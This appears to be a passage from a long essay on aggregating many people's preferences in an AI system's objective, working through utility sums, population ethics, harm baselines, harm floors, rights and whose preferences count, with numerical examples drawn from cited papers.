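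Her defence is weaker if there is an independent scale of well-being. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed one, whose unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If well-being is a count of those units, people's choices between lotteries might fail to track it. The dispute matters less for an AI system meant to satisfy preferences, because Harsanyi's premises can support his sum whatever it is called. It still matters in practice if developers infer utilities from choices between lotteries, because people's caution about their own risks will then affect how the system weighs one person's interests against another's.

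### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

A person's choices don't determine the unit or zero point of her utility function, so doubling all of Rosa's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged. But Broad would then score 4 + 2 = 6 and Divisive 6 + 1 = 7. Doubling Karl's utilities instead gives Broad 2 + 4 = 6 and Divisive 3 + 2 = 5. The winner therefore depends on whose utilities are doubled, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

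Doubling Rosa's utilities has the same effect on the combined score as doubling her weight. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until Rosa's and Karl's utilities are on a common scale. Impartiality also requires a common scale, as does Harsanyi's observer, who has to compare being Rosa with being Karl.

The other functions need different information. Multiplying Karl's utilities by any positive number multiplies both Nash products by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Adding 2 to his utilities raises the product for Broad to 2 × 4 = 8 and for Divisive to 3 × 3 = 9, which reverses the ranking. Under maximin, either adding 2 to his utilities or multiplying them by 4 reverses the ranking.

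| Function | Can changing one person's unit change the winner? | Can moving one person's zero point change the winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |
| Product | No | Yes |

Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions of equality and distribution require them, and uses Edgeworth's noticeable increments to give them a meaning. Another approach sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds up everyone's scores without asking how strongly people feel. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions of this rule by relaxing conditions in Arrow's theorem. One takes the best and worst from the options currently available, and the other from everything that could happen.

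An example by the economist David Pearce shows why the choice of scale matters. A planner must choose between x and y for five children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the scale, each of the four children has a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth has the reverse. Option x wins by 4 to 1. With only two options, this kind of scaling amounts to a majority vote, so it gives one child's death the same weight as another child's loss of one toy.

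We can widen the scale by adding four outcomes that are possible but not available. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. A utility of 0 now means death for every child. If losing a toy is a thousandth as bad as dying, y is worth 0.999 to each child, or 4.995 in total, while x is still worth 4. The wider scale therefore favors y, as almost anyone would want.

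This scaling also makes the result depend on which outcomes are listed as possible. Adding a fate ten times as bad for the fifth child as dying would move death from 0 to 0.9 on that child's scale, and so cut the child's influence on the choice by about nine tenths. Peitler and Schlag object to a related method, arguing that a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing a reference set to suit it. A developer who wrote the list of possible outcomes would have a similar power. The scaling also treats a traveller who loves Cardiff the same as one who finds it the least bad of three cities, because Cardiff gets a 1 from both.

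### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what can go wrong when people assign different probabilities. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

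If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. By her own lights, Alice can expect

(0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27,

and Bob can expect 27 by his. Both prefer this policy to sharing. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights will never follow it. With a weight of r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob, it gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3. The colour makes no difference except at the exact ties, and Critch proves that breaking those ties by colour doesn't help. Every such policy is worse than the colour-dependent one in the eyes of Alice, Bob or both.

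A weighted sum can still be used if the weights change with what the robot observes. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, only if it maximises a weighted sum of the utilities each person expects *in advance*, by that person's own beliefs. When the robot observes something, it must therefore multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to that observation. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 each and the cake looks red, their weights become proportional to 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Alice's weight is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the process to settling a bet.

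The shifts can become extreme over time. After three independent observations, each of which Alice thought 90 per cent likely and Bob thought 10 per cent likely, her weight relative to his has grown by a factor of 9³ = 729. In a system serving a whole population, people who forecast poorly would gradually lose influence over what the system does, including on matters unrelated to forecasting.

There is good reason to doubt that the bet is an improvement. It always gives one person 30 and the other 0, whereas sharing always gives a total of 40, so sharing has the higher expected sum on any single set of probabilities. Alice and Bob both favor the bet only because they disagree about the cake, and at least one of them is badly mistaken. Greaves reports a similar view from the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual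 beliefs do not.

Critch, by contrast, wants rival parties, such as two nations, to agree to build one system instead of competing, and each party will judge the offer by its own beliefs. Using those beliefs seems right for a negotiated system, but much less clearly right for a definition of perfect alignment, which would then count a policy as perfect partly because of people's mistaken beliefs.

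### When the number of people can change

Harsanyi's theorem holds the population fixed, so it doesn't settle whether to use total or average utility when a policy affects how many people exist. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) compares about 10 billion people with very high welfare to about 10,000 billion whose lives are barely acceptable. If welfare per person is 100 in the first population and 0.2 in the second, the totals are 1,000 billion and 2,000 billion, so the larger population ranks higher by total utility. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the general result that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living ranks higher.

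Average utility avoids that result but leads to others that are at least as bad. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100, adding another 1,000 at 80 lowers the average to 90. Adding one person in torment, with a welfare of −1,000, lowers it only to about 98.9. By this measure, it is therefore better to create the tormented person than a thousand people with good lives.

*The Economics of p(doom)* calls an AI planner Benthamite if it maximises total utility and Millian if it maximises average utility. A Rawlsian planner, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person, would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. If it also controlled who existed, it could raise the minimum utility by making sure that the worst-off people were never born.

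The choice between total and average utility matters even if the planner cannot control population. Suppose the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the planner discounts future utility by 2 per cent a year. Counting total utility is then equivalent to counting average utility with a discount rate of 1 per cent. Utility a century from now gets a weight of about 0.37 under the total and 0.14 under the average, so a planner who maximizes total utility will sacrifice more today for later generations.

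The paper's general formula multiplies average utility by the population size raised to a power ν, where 0 gives the Millian planner, 1 gives the Benthamite, and values in between give a compromise. With ν = 0.5, which multiplies average utility by the square root of the population, the 10 billion happy people score higher than the 10,000 billion, but they score lower once the larger population passes 2.5 million billion. Any power above 0 still leads to the repugnant conclusion when the larger population is big enough.

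In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that no formula avoids this kind of problem. He draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which concerns a complete ranking of populations. Suppose the ranking puts some population A, where everyone has a welfare of 100, at least as high as any population with very low welfare, however large. Raising everyone in A to 101 and adding many people at 1 shouldn't make things worse, since the original people benefit and the new lives are worth living. If enough people were added, anyone who cares about equality should find it at least as good to then set everyone's welfare to 2. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is clearly better still. The final population must therefore rank above A, which contradicts the original assumption because a welfare of 3 is very low.

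No complete ranking is compatible with all of these steps. Total utility allows the additions and the levelling, but not the special status of A. Average utility and maximin both rule out adding people with a utility of 1.

Eckersley thinks this already matters for systems that allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests, because they trade off lifespan, quality of life and fertility. He also thinks learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the system still ends up with a complete ranking. Aliman and Kester reply that the theorem doesn't apply to rankings that take account of how the people doing the ranking feel about each prospect. Including those feelings may explain why present people would refuse to move towards the huge population, but it also makes the ranking depend on who is judging. Aliman and Kester accept that members of a huge population might find a move to the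 small one equally repugnant.

Korinek and Balwit cite Eckersley in a footnote for a different claim, that even a sum of everyone's utilities may lead to Pareto-dominated outcomes. Maximising the sum can't do this when the population is fixed and every weight is positive. If option y is better than x for somebody and worse for nobody, then replacing x with y raises at least one term of the sum and lowers none, so a system that maximises the sum will not choose x. Arrhenius does discuss rankings that place one population above another of the same size in which everyone is happier, but only as a possible consequence of avoiding other unwelcome conclusions. Ranking by total utility doesn't have that consequence. The footnote would be correct if someone had a weight of zero, because the system could then choose an outcome that is worse for that person and better for nobody. It would also be correct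 about the cake-splitting robot, which chooses a policy that Alice and Bob both expect to be worse than an alternative.

Eckersley proposes giving up complete rankings. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to which is better. He proves that breaking a cycle like the one above requires leaving at least two comparisons open, because if only one is open, the others together imply an answer to it.

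The system then has to act when its ranking gives no answer. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the unranked options as equally good, and he considers none of them ideal. Treating them as equally good is particularly risky. Suppose the system leaves open whether the additions and the levelling are improvements. If it treats both as ties, it may accept them one after the other and then raise everyone from 2 to 3, ending with a population that it does not rank above A.

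## Weighing benefits to some against harms to others

Almost any system that affects many people leaves some of them worse off. Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit define it, allows for this as long as the balance of good and bad effects is the one society would choose. A system that displaces some workers can therefore be socially aligned, but they suspect that many forms of mass surveillance are not, because the harm may be too great for any benefit to justify. They also point out that society tolerates some large losses, such as those a firm suffers when a rival improves its AI system and takes its customers. Existing norms permit this competition as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law.

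None of this says how to strike the balance. Suppose a system must choose between two actions that affect 100 people, whose utilities share a common scale. Action A gives 90 people +3 each and the other ten −20 each. Action B gives everybody +0.5. The totals are

A: (90 × 3) − (10 × 20) = 70

B: 100 × 0.5 = 50.

The plain sum selects A. The ten can object that each of them loses more than six times as much as anybody else gains. A designer who takes the objection seriously could give losses extra weight, limit how much anyone may lose, require that everyone gain, or forbid some losses outright. Each of these rules depends on what counts as a loss.

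### Baselines for harm

The figures for A and B are changes from some starting point. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes this comparison explicit by measuring each action against a chosen default action. An action harms a person by the amount she would have been better off under the default, and benefits her by the amount she would have been worse off. When the results are uncertain, the paper averages harm and benefit separately over the possible outcomes. Expected benefit minus expected harm then equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

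Counting harm and benefit separately can distinguish actions that have the same expected utility. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 800 of every 1,000 patients survive. But the first saves 300 people who would have died and kills nobody, while the second saves 400 and kills 100 who would have recovered on their own. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the first. A welfare function based only on each patient's chance of survival ranks the two treatments equally.

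The default against which harm is judged can be something other than doing nothing. Suppose clinical guidelines require a doctor to treat a patient, the doctor does not, and the patient dies. The natural comparison is with the required treatment, so the doctor harmed the patient. If a passer-by with no duty of care also leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with no treatment, so the passer-by only failed to help.

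In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action, and apply the definition to disputes about automated systems. In one case, a system that reads brain scans misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved him. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under a policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, and say the same of the dispute over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain. They consider showing where such disagreements lie a merit of their definition. That seems fair, but it also means that no definition of this kind can settle them.

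The choice of baseline affects decisions when losses count for more than gains. Compared with the system doing nothing, B benefits each of the ninety by 0.5, but if A is already in force, switching to B harms each of them by 2.5. The table shows the scores when losses count double. For the coin toss, the baseline is what each person could expect from it.

| Baseline | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
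|---|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 270 − 400 = −130 | 50 | B |
| B is already in force | 225 − 410 = −185 | 0 | B |
| A is already in force | 0 | 205 − 450 = −245 | A |
| A coin toss between A and B | 112.5 − 205 = −92.5 | 102.5 − 225 = −122.5 | A |

Changing the baseline only shifts people's zero points, so it doesn't affect the ranking by the plain sum, and A beats B by 20 whichever baseline is used. But if losses get extra weight, whoever picks the baseline may in effect pick the action. Using the status quo as the baseline favours those who already benefit from it.

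Even comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened, which seems neutral, can excuse too much. Richens and colleagues describe a case where Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have robbed him. Bob ends up no worse off, yet Alice surely harmed him. Mark could defend his polarising recommender in the same way if a rival network would have polarised the same users. Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and measuring only the direct effect of what Alice did. But if Alice shoots Bob painlessly to spare him death by torture, they think the total effect is what matters.

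### Extra weight on losses

Richens and colleagues build an aversion to harm into the objective by subtracting λ times the harm from the person's utility. Apart from a constant, the system then maximises

benefit − (1 + λ) × harm.

The model concerns a single person, but one can extend it to a population by multiplying everyone's losses by a number k before adding them to the gains. If the baseline is the system doing nothing, A scores 270 − 200k and B still scores 50. The two tie at k = 1.1, and any larger k selects B.

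Giving extra weight to losses can reduce the average benefit only slightly. Richens and colleagues applied such a weight to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. They defined harm as leaving a patient with worse symptoms than no drug would have. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day when harm was ignored, and 17.3 when it was given extra weight (λ = 100). Near the best dose, adjusting the dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while lowering the average improvement by only 2 per cent.

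It also demands more knowledge than most training methods use. No one can tell from survival figures alone that the second treatment in the earlier example kills people who would have recovered, since 800 patients in 1,000 survive under both. Richens and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under fairly weak conditions, there is always some change in the environment after which such an objective favours needless harm, meaning harm the system could reduce without lowering the person's expected utility. Retraining in the new environment doesn't help if the objective stays the same. The result applies to reward models learned from human feedback, even if the people giving the feedback penalised harmful actions.

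It is hard to say how large the weight should be. Korinek and Balwit raise a similar difficulty about moral considerations other than consequences, which one can add to a welfare function as negative terms, though it is difficult to determine their weights. And no finite weight protects anyone for certain. If A gave +3 to n people instead of 90, and B still gave +0.5 to everybody, A would score higher whenever

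n > 80k + 2.

With k = 10, A wins if more than 802 people benefit, and with k = 1,000, it wins if more than 80,002 do. Both thresholds are small for a system with hundreds of millions of users.

### Harm floors

A harm floor protects each person directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues call their version harm-bounded alignment. The system maximises

w₁u₁(π) + w₂u₂(π) + … + wₙuₙ(π), subject to uᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for every person i,

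where bᵢ is the lowest expected utility that the designer will allow person i to have.

Suppose nobody's expected utility may fall below −10, measured from the baseline of doing nothing. The system can choose A with probability p and B otherwise, so each of the ten expects

−20p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 20.5p.

This stays at or above −10 if p is at most 10.5/20.5, or about 0.51. The expected total is 50 + 20p, so the best permitted policy achieves about 60. The floor lowers total welfare by about 10 units and still allows A slightly more than half the time.

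Because the floor applies to expectations, somebody can still lose 20, twice the supposed limit. If the system faces this choice only once, there is a 51 per cent chance that all ten people lose that much. A floor that had to hold whatever happened would rule out A. A floor on expected outcomes is easier to defend when a system makes many such choices and small losses average out, but averaging does not help somebody who dies or loses her home.

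It also matters whether the same people lose each time. Suppose the system faces the choice repeatedly and chance picks a new group of ten on each occasion. If it always chooses A, each person can expect

(0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 20) = 0.7

per decision, which is far above the floor and better than the 0.5 that B offers. The floor then permits A every time. It restricts the system only when the losses keep falling on the same people, as they would on job applicants whom a biased screening tool marks down wherever they apply.

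Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that floors act like extra weights. For any policy that maximises welfare subject to the floors, there are numbers ηᵢ, none of them negative, such that the same policy also maximises the sum with weights wᵢ + ηᵢ and no floors. The number ηᵢ is zero for everyone whose expected utility is above their floor. In the example, everybody starts with a weight of 1. If each of the ten has a weight of v instead, A and B tie when

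270 − 200v = 45 + 5v,

which gives v ≈ 1.10, so the floor gives each of the ten an extra weight of about 0.10. This is not quite the same as multiplying losses by 1.1, because it also applies to the 0.5 that each of the ten gains under B.

The weights alone don't reproduce the policy. At v ≈ 1.10, every mixture of A and B scores the same, so a system that maximised only the reweighted sum could choose A every time. It still needs the floor to limit A to 51 per cent.

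The extra weight also lets a designer see how much a slightly higher floor would reduce total welfare before deciding where to set it. Raising the floor from −10 to −9 lowers the highest permitted probability of A to about 0.46 and the expected total by about 0.98, which is the extra weight of 0.098 multiplied by ten people.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors. The first is zero, defined as the utility a person would expect if the system chose at random between the options. The second limits each person's loss to a small fraction of the most she could gain. The third is the maximin value, the highest level that the system can guarantee to everybody. In the example this is 0.5, and only B meets it. The first two floors have the advantage of not requiring comparisons between people, because doubling all of a person's utilities also doubles her floor. The welfare sum that the system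 maximises still requires them.

A floor at the level of a random choice can force the system to choose at random when there is only one decision. Giving A a probability above 1/2 leaves the ten worse off than a coin toss would, and a probability below 1/2 leaves the ninety worse off, so only a coin toss meets everyone's floor. Over many different decisions, the system usually has more options, because it can side with the ten where they have most at stake and with the ninety elsewhere.

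A softer constraint lets people bear losses for the sake of the public. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each person's "public spirit" by a number γ between 0 and 1, and allow a policy only if

(1 − γ) × her loss ≤ γ × society's average gain.

With γ = 0, nobody may end up worse off than at the reference point. Under A, each of the ten loses 20, and the average gain across all 100 people is 0.7. The rule therefore permits A for certain only if γ is at least 20/20.7, or about 0.97, which would require the ten to care almost entirely about the public and very little about themselves.

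### Floors in the Community Alignment data

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 choices between language model responses by over 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices each. They described every response by 15 features a reader might notice, and used each annotator's choices to estimate how much that person valued each feature. They could then calculate each annotator's welfare under any method. Zero welfare meant that the method served the annotator as well as picking between the two responses at random.

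Some annotators' welfare fell below zero under the policy that maximised total welfare, under RLHF, and under a method designed so that nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but mean welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose towards zero.

The loss came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. If one of them left the population, her floor no longer applied and everyone else did better. It is not obvious that the others should always accept this loss. A floor protects people with unusual but harmless tastes, but it equally protects people who want the system to hurt others, unless the designer excludes such wishes from their utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the opposite constraint, which limits how much everyone else may lose to accommodate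 any one person.

The experiment was a calculation, with no system deployed to the annotators. "Harm" meant getting responses that a person liked less than randomly picked ones, which is much milder than losing a job. The results also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If those features omit something that matters to a person, the floor protects her estimated welfare, but her real welfare may be lower.

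Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption that utilities are linear by adding the square of each feature. On choices not used in the fitting, the richer model picked the preferred response 77.3 per cent of the time, against 74.5 per cent for the linear one, but its probabilities were less accurate overall. If people's utilities had this richer form, a system that treated them as linear would lose about 4 per cent of the achievable welfare. The researchers conclude that their findings are robust, which is more convincing for total welfare than for floors. Individuals' calculated welfare under the two models had a correlation of 0.79, so the models could differ on who is worst off, and floors are meant to protect those people.

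### Requiring every user to gain

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* uses the term "uplift" for the objective that every type of user should do better with the algorithm than alone. This objective is stricter than most floors. If each of the 100 people would have a utility of 0 without the system, B achieves uplift and A does not. A mixture of the two achieves it only if the probability of A is below about 0.024.

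The study models an algorithm that shortens a long menu for users, who then choose from the shortlist and sometimes make mistakes. If 99 per cent of users share one set of preferences and 1 per cent have entirely different ones, the shortlist with the highest total welfare serves the 99 per cent and can leave the others worse off than if they had chosen from the full menu. In a simulation with six items, requiring uplift lowered the highest achievable welfare from 0.989 to 0.954, about 3.5 per cent. This was the largest gap in that set of simulations, and it arose when most users had similar preferences.

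A little randomness can achieve uplift where a fixed shortlist fails. If the algorithm occasionally includes an item that only the minority wants, members of the minority will probably choose it and everybody else will mostly ignore it, so the minority gains a lot while the majority loses little. This depends on users being able to ignore what they don't want, which the ten people who lose under A cannot do.

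Uplift is sometimes impossible, for instance when people's favourites differ so much that they can't all fit on the shortlist. Requiring uplift then doesn't help a designer decide whom to disappoint, whereas the designer can lower a harm floor until some policy satisfies it.

Uplift also has problems that come from its baseline, which is how well a person would choose alone. The study used sushi rankings from about 5,000 people to examine algorithms that offered three of five kinds. Once people were fairly good at choosing for themselves, further improvement reduced the share whom any of the algorithms helped. A person who chooses badly alone is easy to uplift, so an algorithm may meet the requirement while helping her very little. The requirement also covers only users. Mark's recommender could leave every user better off while its effects on politics harm people who never joined the network.

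### Rights as limits on trade-offs

Loss weights and floors still treat harm as a quantity, whereas rights can forbid certain treatment however much others would gain from it. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as a common way for society to express the preferences it generally agrees on while leaving other choices open. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights to access information and to be forgotten.

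In the formal definition, a right removes policies from the feasible set Π before anybody adds up welfare. If taking 20 from a person violates her rights, policy A is excluded, whether 90 people or 90 million would gain from it.

Rights and floors also protect against different things. A firm can lose all its business to a better competitor without any violation of its rights, even if its owners fall far below any reasonable floor. Secret state surveillance can violate a woman's right to privacy even if she never notices it and her measured welfare doesn't change. In their example, Korinek and Balwit treat mass surveillance as a harm that may outweigh the benefits, but someone who regards privacy as a right would object even if the harm were small.

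Absolute rights are hard to apply to risks. Every ambulance journey carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, so a right against any chance of being killed would forbid ambulances. If the right instead permits risks below one in a million, a system that imposes a risk just under that on each of 100 million people can be expected to kill nearly 100 of them. Rights can also conflict. If every available policy violates somebody's right, Π is empty and the definition selects no policy until someone decides which right may be violated.

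### Many small benefits against one grave harm

All these devices reflect a disagreement about whether small benefits to many people can ever add up to justify a grave harm to one. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes a well-known case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match ends in an hour, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching.

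A sum of utilities won't favor rescuing Jones if the audience is large enough. If his hour of pain is 100,000 times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, the sum favors leaving him there once the audience exceeds 100,000. On Scanlon's own view, contractualism, what matters is the strength of each individual's objection, and no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

Defenders of aggregation can point out that people accept such trades for themselves. If the 100 people, like Harsanyi's observer, did not know who would be among the ten, each would expect 0.7 from A and 0.5 from B, and ruling out A would go against everyone's wishes. A football fan might accept a tiny risk of being in Jones's position for uninterrupted matches. This is a good argument for policies whose victims nobody can predict. It is much weaker when the system can predict who will lose, because the ten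 then never had a nine-in-ten chance of gaining.

Refusing to aggregate at all also has unattractive results. Sakamoto considers a strong principle: for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should each accept to provide it. He combines this with three standard conditions: the ranking must treat everybody alike, favour any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, and stay the same if every person in the population is replaced by the same number of copies. The only rule that meets all these requirements is maximin with ties broken by the next worst-off person. Under that rule, a barely noticeable gain for the worst-off person justifies enormous losses for everyone else, provided they remain better off than she is.

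Most people would want something in between, but Sakamoto proves that two moderate principles conflict. A simplified version of his argument starts with one poor person at a welfare of 10 and 93 well-off people at 100. The first principle, which protects the poor, holds that raising a poor person's welfare by 10 is worth a loss of 1 to each of any number of well-off people. The second, which allows some aggregation, holds that a loss of 1 to one person is acceptable if at least three others gain 2 each.

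Applying the first principle three times takes the poor person from 10 to 40 and the others from 100 to 97. Each application of the second principle then takes 1 from the poor person and gives 2 each to a different three of the others. After 31 applications, the poor person is at 40 − 31 = 9 and the others are at 97 + 2 = 99. Each step was acceptable, yet everybody is worse off than at the start. So no transitive ranking, even one that leaves some pairs of options unranked, can satisfy both principles and also place an outcome lower when it is worse for everyone.

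The second principle is the weak point. Each loss of 1 is small, but 31 of them add up to the kind of grave loss that the first principle was meant to prevent. Sakamoto agrees that one should limit how far such a principle applies, but thinks a limit would not change his results much. Some philosophers give up transitivity instead. An AI system that makes many separate decisions about the same person faces this problem in practice. If it approves each small loss separately, it can impose a total loss that it would have rejected as a single decision, so any limit has to apply to the running total.

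Sakamoto's own solution counts the beneficiaries as a share of the population. He constructs a ranking that accepts a small loss to one person if a large enough proportion of people gain substantially, and still protects the poor. It scores an outcome by

L × (total shortfall below a poverty line) + (1 − L) × average welfare,

where shortfalls are negative and L is between 0 and 1. Put the poverty line at 0 and let L = 0.02. Under A, the ten have a total shortfall of −200, which contributes −4 to the score. However many people gain 3, the average stays below 3 and contributes less than 2.94. A's score is therefore always negative, while B's is 0.49, so no number of beneficiaries can make A the better choice.

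A drawback is that the rule's verdicts depend on the size of the population. In a town of 100 people who all start at 0, suppose a system would lower one person to −1 and raise the others to 0.5. The average adds about 0.48 to the score and the shortfall subtracts 0.02, so the system is an improvement. In a country of 100 identical towns, the average is the same but the shortfall subtracts 2, so the rule rejects the system for the country as a whole even though it accepts it for every town. Sakamoto lets L vary with the size of the population, but he proves that no choice of L can remove the dependence entirely without giving up one of his principles or another standard condition.

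## Whose preferences count, and which of their preferences

If a designer's rule accepts a system for every town but rejects it for the country, she has to know whether she is working for the towns or the country. The definition of perfect alignment raises the broader question of whose preferences count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds that the usual description of alignment as acting on human values also leaves this question open. Someone has to choose both the people and the utility functions that represent them.

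### Drawing the boundary

Korinek and Balwit describe three "spheres" of social alignment: groups such as companies, clubs and cities; countries; and the world. In their main example, two large corporations compete by improving their AI systems. Each corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers want it to do well, so a system that takes customers from the rival is socially aligned at the level of its own company. Although the system does a lot of harm to the rival's workers, shareholders and suppliers, Korinek and Balwit count it as aligned at the level of society because society's norms permit such competition.

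The formula can give a different answer. Suppose an improved system is worth 5 to each of 100 people at the first company, −6 to each of 100 people at the rival, and 0.2 to each of 1,000 customers.

| Population counted | Total change in utility |
|---|---|
| First company | +500 |
| Both companies | −100 |
| Both companies and the customers | +100 |

Widening the group whose preferences count reverses the verdict twice. If the customers gained only 0.05 each, the last total would be −50, and a system that maximised the sum would reject the improvement. The improvement would still pass Korinek and Balwit's test, since consumers would benefit and the company would break no law. Alignment with society can therefore mean that a system does what society would choose, or merely that it stays within what society allows.

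Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. Their examples of near-universal agreement worldwide are basic safety measures against human extinction, human involvement in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons, and not letting AI replace all human labour unless people have another means of living. They don't think alignment with each country is enough, because countries compete, especially militarily.

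One way to set the boundary is to count everyone the system affects. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) suggest roughly this in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They would count all of humanity for a system that affects everyone, and only the people affected for something like a local government. But who is affected depends on what the system does. For example, a system that picks the site of a waste plant affects different valleys under different policies.

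The obvious remedy is to count everyone whom any available policy could affect. This is harmless under a sum, because a person whose utility never varies adds the same amount to every score, but under maximin such a person may create ties. If the clinic in the earlier example had a fourth patient with a utility of 0.5 whatever the system did, Early, Mixed and Late would all tie at 0.5, and the system would need the tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

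### Future people, children and animals

Yudkowsky expected trillions of people or more to live in the future, but he proposed consulting only those already alive, about six billion when he wrote. Future people would matter to the result only as far as living people care about them. Konya and colleagues also count only the living, though they consider it an open question whether a person's wishes should count after death.

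The difference between counting future people directly and counting them through others can be large. Suppose a policy gives ten living people 1 each and later costs forty people 1 each. Counted directly, the total is 10 − 40 = −30. If only the ten count, and each of them minds every future person's loss c times as much as a loss of her own, the total is

10 × (1 − 40c).

The policy then looks bad only if c is above 1/40. But direct counting creates problems for the formula. It makes the number of people, n, depend on the policy, which reopens the choice between total and average welfare. The utility functions also depend on the policy, because different policies lead to different people being born, or to the same people growing up wanting different things.

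Children already exist, so they don't make n uncertain, but their utility functions are hard to determine. Konya and colleagues hold that only deliberate, voluntary actions show what a person wills, and a newborn performs none. If she counts, a parent or an official has to supply her preferences. An older child has preferences of her own, but a designer must choose between what she wants now and what she will want as an adult. Her adult preferences will depend partly on how the system treats her in the meantime.

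The population that Konya and colleagues describe doesn't include animals, which appear only in statements that people can endorse or reject, such as "Do not harm animals unnecessarily." If nobody cared about animals, a system could make them suffer without lowering its score. Including them in the population would avoid this, but it would require a scale for comparing a hen's loss with a farmer's gain. Since animals far outnumber people, that scale would largely determine the result. Yudkowsky's approach could also help animals, by asking what people would want after further moral growth. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices people might come to see as crimes.

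Counting animals or future people directly risks counting them twice, once for themselves and once through the people who care about them. Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore any concern for others' welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, that makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. This rule would prevent the double counting.

### Four kinds of preference

A designer who has settled who counts still needs to know what each person wants. Korinek and Balwit note that an AI system could follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Yudkowsky gives an example in which several of these differ. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B.

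Fred's *expressed* preference (what he states) and his *revealed* preference (what his choice shows) are both for A. His *informed* preference, what he would prefer if he knew the facts, is for B. In a second case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. More facts about Steve might not change his mind, but his *idealised* preference, what he would prefer if he were more like the person he wishes to be, is to leave Steve alone.

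Expressed preferences are easy to collect but depend on how one asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the two carry the same information. People's preferences also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

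Using revealed preferences avoids relying on what people say, but people can choose carelessly. Konya and colleagues don't count mindless swiping through a social network feed as evidence of a person's will. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and values. A person can act on a short-term want that conflicts with her goals, commitments and values, so a record of her choices doesn't show which of the four a system should serve.

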